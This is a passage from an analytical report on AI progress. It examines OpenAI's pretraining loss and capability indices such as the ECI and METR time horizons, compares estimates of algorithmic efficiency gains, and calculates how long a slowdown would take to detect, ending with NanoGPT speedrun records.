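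Part of the shortfall could also come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the series doesn't correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that cuts the same code into fewer, longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 3% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.94. That rise is nearly as large as the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so the tokenizer change may hide some of the improvement after 2023.

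Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact. One reason is that newer models have trained more heavily on code, which would improve their predictions of OpenAI's code more than of text in general. The test set was also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the curve. That doubt seems justified for the fall in 2026, because one tokenizer change in 2024 can't produce a steep decline two years later, and a small test set is less of a problem when every model is tested on the same one. Anthropic's curve, measured on other data, bends in the same direction.

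The remaining explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research. OpenAI expects most of this speed-up to come later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. AI probably helped little in the flat years. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. Coding agents had improved a great deal by 2026, so the trial is weak evidence about Spud or its successors.

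The next few models should help distinguish a catch-up from a lasting acceleration. A catch-up should fade once the accumulated research and spare compute are used up, whereas AI-driven research should keep loss falling at its recent pace or faster. OpenAI expects further large changes in capability at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the pace since February 2026, or around three years at the average pace of the years before.

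### Capability during the flat years

The table sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from an Epoch AI table compiled around the end of 2025.

| Model | Release | Loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.99 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.90 | 128 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.90 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.88 | 137 |
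| o3 | April 2025 | 0.90 | 147 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4's | 152 |

GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, scored only about 2.5 points higher, compared with a gain of 7 points in the year before. This difference is well within the margin of error, but it helps explain why claims that progress had stalled sounded plausible in 2024. Over the next 11 months, the score rose by 18 points with no change in loss, or by 22 points according to the Anthropic scores cited earlier. Much of this gain came from reinforcement learning, which trained models to reason at length before answering.

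Other measures also show that progress sped up, at least across the industry. Besides the 90% acceleration in the best ECI score after April 2024, Epoch AI finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October of that year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's later update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the more recent models, half the original trend's seven months. In mid-2025, well before the loss began to fall again, METR reported that autonomous capabilities might be advancing faster than their long-term trend.

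ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes, but that beyond half an hour difficulty rises steadily with length. Leading models' horizons passed through the two-to-thirty-minute range between 2023 and late 2024, so they grew quickly with little real gain in ability just before the measured acceleration. This suggests that the true acceleration was larger.

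Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration and found none in the index built from WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. Progress on WeirdML still continued at its old pace, since a single straight line fitted the results best.

### Why the two kinds of measure broke at different dates

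The ECI sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat, but not in early 2026, when the loss began to fall sharply. METR's capability index shows no break in trend in 2026 either. This is puzzling if a better base model improves everything built on it.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to work through a problem or correct a mistake. The capability indices let models use many tokens, so improvement in the second skill raises their scores. Pretraining loss doesn't measure that skill, and OpenAI likewise says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the loss. If OpenAI made most of its gains from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and from pretraining in 2026, capability could have followed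 one steady trend even though the trend in loss changed sharply.

The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports. The hypothesis fits Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models, in which large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved ECI scores but barely changed the loss. It would be easier to test if companies published benchmark scores at a fixed number of output tokens. The indices may also be reaching their limits. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

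### One frontier, several laboratories

A frontier curve follows whichever company is ahead, so a break in it may reflect a change at only one company. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that this happened with the ECI. OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024 and overtook the rest. Anthropic's models show no break in that year. Their rate of improvement also roughly doubled late in 2025, from a somewhat faster starting pace, and they then took the lead.

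People have attributed Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research. Nobody explained OpenAI's earlier acceleration that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether both had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. In that case each company has had one acceleration of about twofold, and it would be wrong to multiply them and conclude that AI now improves four times as fast as before.

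The data on Anthropic's models fit more than one trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of these data with different groups of models and different trend lines. A sudden jump with the first of the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the points well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of slope. The graph has too few models to show how much of the improvement came from a single jump.

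OpenAI's flat pretraining loss from 2023 to 2025 does not by itself show that the technology stalled, because it came from one company that was putting its effort elsewhere. Intel's delays at 10 nm similarly looked like a problem for the whole chip industry until TSMC took the lead.

### What a flat loss costs

Capability can rise while the loss stands still, but probably more slowly than if both improved. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimated how much more slowly from 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured every base model's loss on the same recent text, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted

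ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain in capability among models with equal losses, was 6.9 points (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress (52%, range 35% to 75%) would have happened with no improvement in loss. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens Ord's objection to using code.

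OpenAI's record in the flat years is compatible with this estimate. The ECI rose by about 5 points in the eight months from o3 to GPT-5.2, or 8 a year, while Epoch AI estimates that the frontier as a whole was improving by 16.6 a year. The two scores have error margins of several points, so this is only suggestive. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 was much larger, but it included the one-time introduction of reasoning, and Ivanov's sample contains no models from before that change.

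Flat loss therefore held models back, but a new source of progress more than made up for it. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models, especially if companies could no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort into other ways of improving models. They might then find more gains there, or use them up sooner.

### Does it matter that capability has no true scale?

The sceptical view of capability scales described earlier applies to all of these trends. As with IQ, the spacing of ECI points comes from the statistical model, so a rise from 115 to 130 need not represent the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100. Loss has a definite meaning as an average prediction error, but equal reductions in it need not bring equal gains in ability. Benchmark designers also choose tasks with current models in mind. If tests came to reward step-by-step reasoning just as models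 learned it, the ECI and the time horizon would both have accelerated for that artificial reason, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 90%, but a weaker reason to doubt that capability kept growing, because changing the spacing of the scale would not change the order of the models. To call the period a stall, a critic would need a scale on which the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 was small compared with earlier steps. Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that mattered in each period, and found dramatic improvement both times.

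### Scores

For the loss, "doubling time" is the time the reducible loss takes to halve. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and halving the reducible loss takes 49 to 88 times the compute, so it should have halved about every two years. A stall would then have to last about six years, or three halving times. OpenAI's loss fell slowly enough to qualify for only about three years, from March 2023 to February 2026. Better training methods would have shortened the earlier halving time, but three years could count as a stall only if they had doubled the pace of progress.

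| Series | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time | Signal readable | Stall | Score | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2023–2026 | about 2 years | Little improvement for three years | Late 2024, inside OpenAI | No | False alarm | – |
| METR's time horizon, from 2024 | 7 months | about 3.5 months | No signal | No | Correct all-clear so far | – |
| Best ECI score, from 2024 | Not defined | Not defined; yearly gain rose by 90% | No signal | No | Correct all-clear so far | – |

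## How is algorithmic efficiency estimated, and is it slowing?

No published estimate shows that gains in algorithmic efficiency are slowing. But the estimates range from about 1.2-fold to 60-fold a year, and none of the methods used could reliably detect a moderate slowdown.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given performance, compared with an earlier method. If a new method matches an old model with a tenth of the compute, efficiency has risen tenfold. Researchers estimate it by measuring the compute that newer methods need to match an old model, by fitting a formula to many published models, or by removing innovations from a modern model one at a time.

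The rate of algorithmic efficiency progress matters for forecasting whether AI research will speed itself up without more compute or staff. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that knowing the true rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about this, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

### Matching an old model with less compute

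Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimated how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They trained each design on the same images as AlexNet and counted the operations it took to reach that accuracy. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. The reduction came from making 22 times fewer passes through the images and using half as many operations per pass.

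The intermediate results show no clear slowdown. Efficiency had risen 4.3-fold by 2014, doubling about every 13 months, and rose another tenfold by 2019, doubling about every 17 months. Because there are only six record-setting models, this difference is weak evidence of a slowdown.

Small choices in the method change the estimate. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, the estimated gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The accuracy that newer models have to match matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every three weeks for 88%.

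Efficiency estimates for language models also depend on the test used. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less compute. Its compute advantage over another open model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, was 47-fold on code but only 15-fold on mathematical reasoning. These figures compare companies at about the same date, so they are weak evidence of how fast efficiency improves each year.

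The highest yearly estimate also comes from matching. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each of several capability levels, and found that it halved about every two months. This probably overstates progress in training methods, because small models can learn from the outputs of larger ones (distillation), and the small model's total doesn't include the compute spent on the larger model.

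### Fitting a formula to many models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added time to the scaling law described earlier:

L = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and training text. A model released later performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so overall efficiency grows at the rate a + b. The formula leaves out the irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

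Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their estimates imply a gain of about 22,000-fold when extended over 2014 to 2023, though later work often quotes that figure for 2012 to 2023. They warn that they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

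The researchers also tested whether the rate of progress had changed by comparing it before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cut-off year in every comparison, though usually only slightly. They acknowledge that the test could easily miss a modest change.

Ho and colleagues also found that better algorithms and data use accounted for 41% of the improvement between a 2012 language model and a 2016 one, but only 7% of the improvement between a 2018 model and GPT-3. They attribute the drop mainly to rapid growth in compute. It doesn't necessarily mean that algorithmic progress slowed, because the share due to algorithms can shrink even while algorithms improve as fast as ever.

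### Bias in the choice of models

The formula assumes that every developer was equally efficient in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers differ in efficiency and choose how much to scale up after seeing how well their algorithms work.

The resulting bias can go either way. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of their advantage to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let a developer lead the market with less data, the regression overestimates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

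To see which case applies, Whitfill compared estimates of β, the exponent that describes how much extra data helps. Controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed, gave about 0.37, while the regression gave 0.04. Because the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, the regression's estimate of that rate could be about nine times too high.

Whitfill calls this correction a first-pass estimate, and it is probably too large. Applying it to the whole rate would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Experiments have found larger gains than that even in tiny models. Ho and colleagues had offered another explanation for their low exponent, the scale of the models in their data.

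Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided part of this problem by first comparing models that shared the same algorithms and data. They used capability scores from the statistical framework behind the ECI and assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Within a family of models trained in the same way, b is constant, so the slope gives k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. With that value, b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

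The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1-fold to 50-fold a year, mostly because k is hard to determine. The Llama 2 family alone implies 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. The calculation also assumes that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models.

### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In their first experiments, they took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models.

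Most innovations made little difference. Models needed 17% more compute with an older activation function, the simple formula applied inside each layer, than with a newer one, and 44% more with an older way of encoding word order. Schedules for adjusting the learning rate differed by less than 5%. The largest gain in this group was 87%, from changing the point in each layer at which the model rescales its internal signals.

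Multiplying such results overstates the total gain. Multiplication implied a 3.6-fold gain from four of the changes, but reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.3-fold. The parts of an old design suit one another, so putting one of them into a modern design makes that part look worse than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T.

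They also found that, at about 10¹⁵ operations, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that reads text one token at a time. Adding other studies' estimates of the gains from better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to about 76-fold. That is still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

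Larger runs explained most of the gap. As compute increased, the Transformer's reducible loss fell faster than the LSTM's, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.067. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067) to match a Transformer trained with compute C, so the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.4, more than doubling with every tenfold increase in compute.

The other innovation whose benefit grows with scale is the Chinchilla rebalancing of 2022. Developers had previously put most additional compute into larger models, following a 2020 OpenAI study by Kaplan and colleagues. The 2022 scaling law showed that they should increase the amount of training text about as quickly as model size.

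The revised version of the study extrapolates these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, its figure for a 2023 training budget:

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of total gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

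The two innovations that depend on scale account for 88% of the gain. (An earlier version of the paper estimated a 6,930-fold gain for a larger budget, with 91% coming from these two innovations.) The current total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenizers and many small innovations could explain the difference.

The total is much less certain than the finding that scale matters. The largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters, so the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than any used in the experiments. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% could put the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the small runs. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap.

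### A slowdown caused by compute

If an innovation's benefit grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers because they are always twice as efficient.

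This dependence can also create an apparent slowdown. In this invented example, researchers discover one new algorithm in year 0 and never improve it. Its advantage over the old algorithm equals the square root of the compute used, with compute in year 0 set at 1. Compute grows tenfold every two years until year 4, then only doubles every two years.

| Year | Compute | Measured efficiency, old algorithm = 1 | Doubling time since previous row |
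|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.2 years |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 1.2 years |
| 6 | 200 | 14 | 4 years |
| 8 | 400 | 20 | 4 years |

An observer would see steady algorithmic progress for four years, then a 70% drop in its growth rate, even though research stopped in year 0. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the first half of this error, in which people mistake one algorithm's growing advantage for a stream of new algorithms. If compute stopped growing, measured efficiency would stop growing too, and this would count as a stall under the scoring rule.

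*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. Real innovations are unlikely to depend on scale that much, but slower growth in compute could still delay progress. Existing innovations would gain less from scale, and researchers might overlook new ones whose benefits appear only in large models.

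Davidson (2026) replies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies probably measure progress in a way that avoids most of this problem. Davidson guesses that they compare each new model with their own algorithms from a year or less before, not with LSTMs. In the table above, such a comparison would correctly show no progress after year 0.

A small bias would remain, which Davidson illustrates with made-up numbers. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The apparent efficiency gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should use its 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

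On a log scale, the corrected rate is about a quarter lower. Davidson considers this kind of bias small, and it is much smaller than the difference between 63% and zero. But nobody outside the companies knows whether they measure progress this way. Davidson asks them to publish both figures.

### Better data or better models?

Most of the work described so far barely covers training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the contribution of data by combining published model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Losses on different text collections aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

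Better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold over the six years, and better models improved it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold improvement, or a doubling every 13 months.

The 2019 collection contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to select useful pages. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most software progress may come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name.

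These results don't contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, whose 88% is a share of a total that leaves out data. Patel and Han also start two years after the Transformer appeared, so they miss the largest innovation in the other study.

Patel and Han doubt that data quality matters as much in large models as in small ones, because large models can learn from poor text without losing much capacity for the rest. They add that better designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that efficiency estimates at small scale can't measure. If data did drive most of the progress, a shortage of new text could stall it unless text written by AI models is a good substitute, which they say they have no particular reason to expect.

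### Is efficiency slowing?

The table brings the estimates together. Yearly gains are calculated from the totals where a study gives only a total.

| Estimate | Period | Scale | Method | Gain per year | Slowdown found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy | Matching | 1.7-fold | No |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Small to very large | Regression | 2.7-fold | No, but a weak test |
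| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 10¹⁵ operations | Removing innovations | 1.2-fold | Not tested |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10²² operations | Extrapolated experiments | 2.1-fold | Not tested |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 10¹⁹ operations | Experiments on data and models | 1.9-fold | Not tested |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | To 2025 | Leading models | Regression on capability scores | 6-fold (1 to 50) | No |
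| MIRI | Recent models | Smallest model at each level | Matching | 60-fold | Not tested |

Progress appears to accelerate greatly from the first row of the table to the sixth, but to slow from the second to the fifth. Both changes could come entirely from differences in method and scale, so it would be a mistake to read the table as a history.

Several other estimates are close to threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives about 3.5-fold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about 3-fold, but it measures the cost of running models rather than training them, so its agreement with the other estimates means less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2-fold to 6-fold from a 2024 study, which matches the 95% range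 of Ho and colleagues and so probably isn't independent evidence.

The case for a slowdown after 2017 based on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues depends on assigning the Transformer's whole 352-fold gain to the years up to its publication. Efficiency then grew about 3.2-fold a year from 2012 to 2017 and only 1.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. But developers obtained most of the gain after 2017, as they trained larger Transformers, so dating it to when they obtained it would spread it over those later years. The calculation also omits gains from data, and adding the yearly gain that Patel and Han found would raise the later rate to about 2.2-fold.

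Evidence from after 2023 suggests faster progress, if anything. The capability scores used by Ho, Denain and colleagues rose by 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 points a year afterwards. With k at 0.168, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute reported by the *International AI Safety Report* accounts for 0.27 points of each figure. The rest, due to algorithms, rose from 0.08 to 0.42 points a year. These numbers are rough, and they include gains from longer reasoning, which uses more compute when a model answers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham reported that OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen faster since early 2026. Part of that may come from larger training runs.

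### Scores

The estimates for recent years are too inconsistent to give a doubling time, so only the two older series have a score. Even in those, a modest slowdown could have gone unnoticed, because detecting one takes years of data.

| Series | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time | Signal readable | Stall | Score | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 13 months | 17 months | No clear signal | No | Correct all-clear | – |
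| Language models, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months on average | Slightly shorter after each cut-off year | No signal | No | Correct all-clear | – |
| Language models, since 2023 | No consistent series | No consistent series | Unknown | No sign of one | Not scored | Unknown |

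## How long would a slowdown in algorithmic progress take to show?

If algorithmic progress fell to half its usual rate, public data would probably take three to five years to show it. Published models scatter widely around the trend, and outsiders have to guess how much compute went into most of them. Small training contests measure progress far more precisely, but only for the kind of model they cover.

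### The calculation

Suppose that n models appear at even intervals over T years, and an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithm of their algorithmic efficiency. The slope is the rate of progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. If models scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, the slope has a standard error of about

σ × √(12/n) / T

By convention, a change is significant if chance alone would produce one that large at most 5% of the time, which takes a difference of 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that test, the true change must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With r models a year, n equals rT, and the wait is

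T = (9.7 × σ / (Δ × √r))^(2/3)

where Δ is the change in slope.

A doubling time of eight months, close to the published estimate for language models, is 0.45 orders of magnitude a year. If the rate halves, Δ is 0.225. Let σ be 0.5, so a typical model is about three times more or less efficient than the trend, and assume the old slope is already well known. The first row of the table gives the wait under these assumptions, and each later row changes one of them.

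| Case | Years to detect, 20 models a year | Years to detect, 5 models a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rate halves | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Rate drops to a quarter | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Progress stops | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Rate halves at a known date, lines joined | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Rate halves, models come in related families of four | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Rate halves, compute guesses add as much scatter again | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Rate halves, scatter of only 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

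Under the scoring rule, a technology that doubled every eight months has stalled once its growth has stayed below a quarter of the old rate for two years. Even with 20 models a year, detecting a drop to a quarter takes 2.2 years, so the technology would meet the rule's definition of a stall before the data could show it. Crop scientists wait longer to detect a plateau, 4 to 18 years, but yields grow so slowly that they would double less than once in that time. At one doubling every eight months, efficiency would double more than four times during a wait of 2.9 years.

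An analyst can detect a slowdown much sooner by knowing when the change happened and where the old trend stood on that date. A line fitted only to the new models can tilt about its midpoint, and no model is further than T/2 from that midpoint, where T is the time since the change. If the line has to start at the old trend's known position, it can tilt only about that end, and the latest models are a full T away. The average squared distance from the pivot rises from T²/12 to T²/3, which halves the standard error of the slope and cuts the wait by 37%.

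A slowdown takes longer to detect when many of the models are related. Models from one company share code, data and staff, so they tend to lie on the same side of the trend. If models come in families of four, and deviations from the trend within each family have a correlation of 0.5, 20 models provide only as much information as eight independent ones.

The old slope isn't well known either. Ho and colleagues put the 95% range for the halving time of compute at 5 to 14 months, or 0.26 to 0.72 orders of magnitude a year. That implies a standard error of about 0.12, while the test above needs a combined error of 0.08 or less. If we take the range literally, no amount of new data would be enough. That is probably too pessimistic, because some of the uncertainty comes from converting loss into compute, and errors in that conversion would distort the old and new slopes alike.

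### Tests for a breakpoint

Econometricians use the Chow test when they can name the date of a suspected change in advance. It checks whether fitting separate lines to the data before and after that date reduces the squared errors by more than the extra parameters would by chance.

Usually nobody knows the date of a break in advance. The Bai–Perron method searches for the dates that reduce the errors most, first for one break, then two, and so on. It applies stricter thresholds because trying many dates raises the chance of finding a false break. It also needs a minimum number of observations on each side of a break, often 15% of the record. In an eleven-year series with evenly spaced models, that means it can't place a break in the most recent 20 months, the period a forecaster cares about most.

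The stricter thresholds are necessary because the best of many dates will often look significant by chance. An analyst who tried ten independent dates at the 5% level would find at least one false break 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. In a common version of the corrected test, a break must exceed about three standard errors instead of two, which lengthens the basic wait from 2.9 years to about 3.5.

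The analyst can set the threshold with a bootstrap, much as Lin and Huybers did for wheat plateaus. This means running the full two-line search on thousands of artificial records with a steady trend and reshuffled errors. A break in the real record counts only if it is stronger than the one the search finds in 95% of the artificial records. The reshuffling should move whole families of models together, or the artificial records will be less erratic than real ones.

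Ho, Denain and colleagues tested a looser method on simulated benchmark results, some with a sudden acceleration in capability and some without. The method fitted two lines with a freely estimated breakpoint and raised an alarm if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a set threshold. At moderate noise, it detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration, and that rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

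Much of the method's speed comes from those false alarms. If one period in ten contained a real change and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. On the real data, it detected the April 2024 acceleration but estimated it at 1.95-fold, just below the twofold threshold. The simulations also support the formula above. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, close to the factor of 8^(2/3) = 4 that the formula predicts.

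### What makes this series harder

Companies rarely publish the compute used to train their leading models. Random errors in outside estimates only add scatter, but errors that grow over time can hide a slowdown or produce a false one. If analysts underestimated training compute by a further factor of 1.7 each year, the error would offset a halving of the true rate. Ho said in MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* that a lack of good data made the formula hard to fit even for the older models.

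Secret methods cause a different error. A researcher who tests published techniques measures public knowledge, which can fall behind the best private methods or catch up with them. An apparent slowdown might mean only that companies have stopped publishing.

The formula also assumes that progress is smooth apart from the scatter, and it may not be. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two innovations supplied most of the gains between 2012 and 2023. If such innovations arrive at random, about once every five and a half years, the chance of a three-year stretch without one is 58%. Detecting a halving of that rate with 80% power would take more than a century, long enough for the old rate to have produced about 23 innovations. Developers benefit from a large innovation gradually as they scale up, so the efficiency record looks smoother than the discoveries behind it, which makes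 a long gap between innovations even harder to see.

Benchmarks also saturate. Under the curve that Ho, Denain and colleagues fit to benchmark scores, a small gain in capability raises a score of 95% by only about a fifth as much as it raises a score of 50%. Combining old and new benchmarks partly solves this, but a recent slowdown would have to show up on the newest tests, whose difficulty is the least certain because few models do well on them.

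### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Entrants have to reach a pretraining loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The hardware, data and target stay the same, so nobody has to estimate the compute. The target can't saturate because the contest measures the time taken to reach it.

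The table gives selected records. The figures up to May 2025 come from Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's official page. The later figures come from *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an essay by one of the contestants; METR (2026); and djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026).

| Date | Record, minutes | Halving time since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | – |
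| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | 5 months |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | 0.7 months |
| 26 January 2025 | 2.93 | 2.9 months |
| 25 May 2025 | 2.98 | about 19 years |
| October 2025 | 2.33 | about 13 months |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | about 7 months |
| May 2026 | 1.35 | over 2 years |

The record appears to get worse in early 2025 because the organisers changed the timing rules and updated the software. Together these changes added 2.8% to the time of an unchanged program. The halving time for that row corrects for this increase.

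The record time halved every two months over the first eight months. Relative to that rate, a stall would be a halving time of at least eight months, lasting six months. The contest met that definition when the record stayed near three minutes from late January until July 2025. Since then the halving time has been about nine months, still close to the limit.

But the first eight months are a poor baseline, because contestants were mostly catching up with existing research. METR classified the first 77 records and found that only one of the first 20 introduced a new idea, the Muon optimizer, compared with a third of the later ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the study by Gundlach and colleagues, compares recent speedrun entries with the original GPT-2 of 2019 and finds that efficiency at this scale grew 1.6-fold a year. From January 2025 to May 2026, the speedrun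 improved about 1.8-fold a year, so progress had not slowed relative to the seven-year trend.

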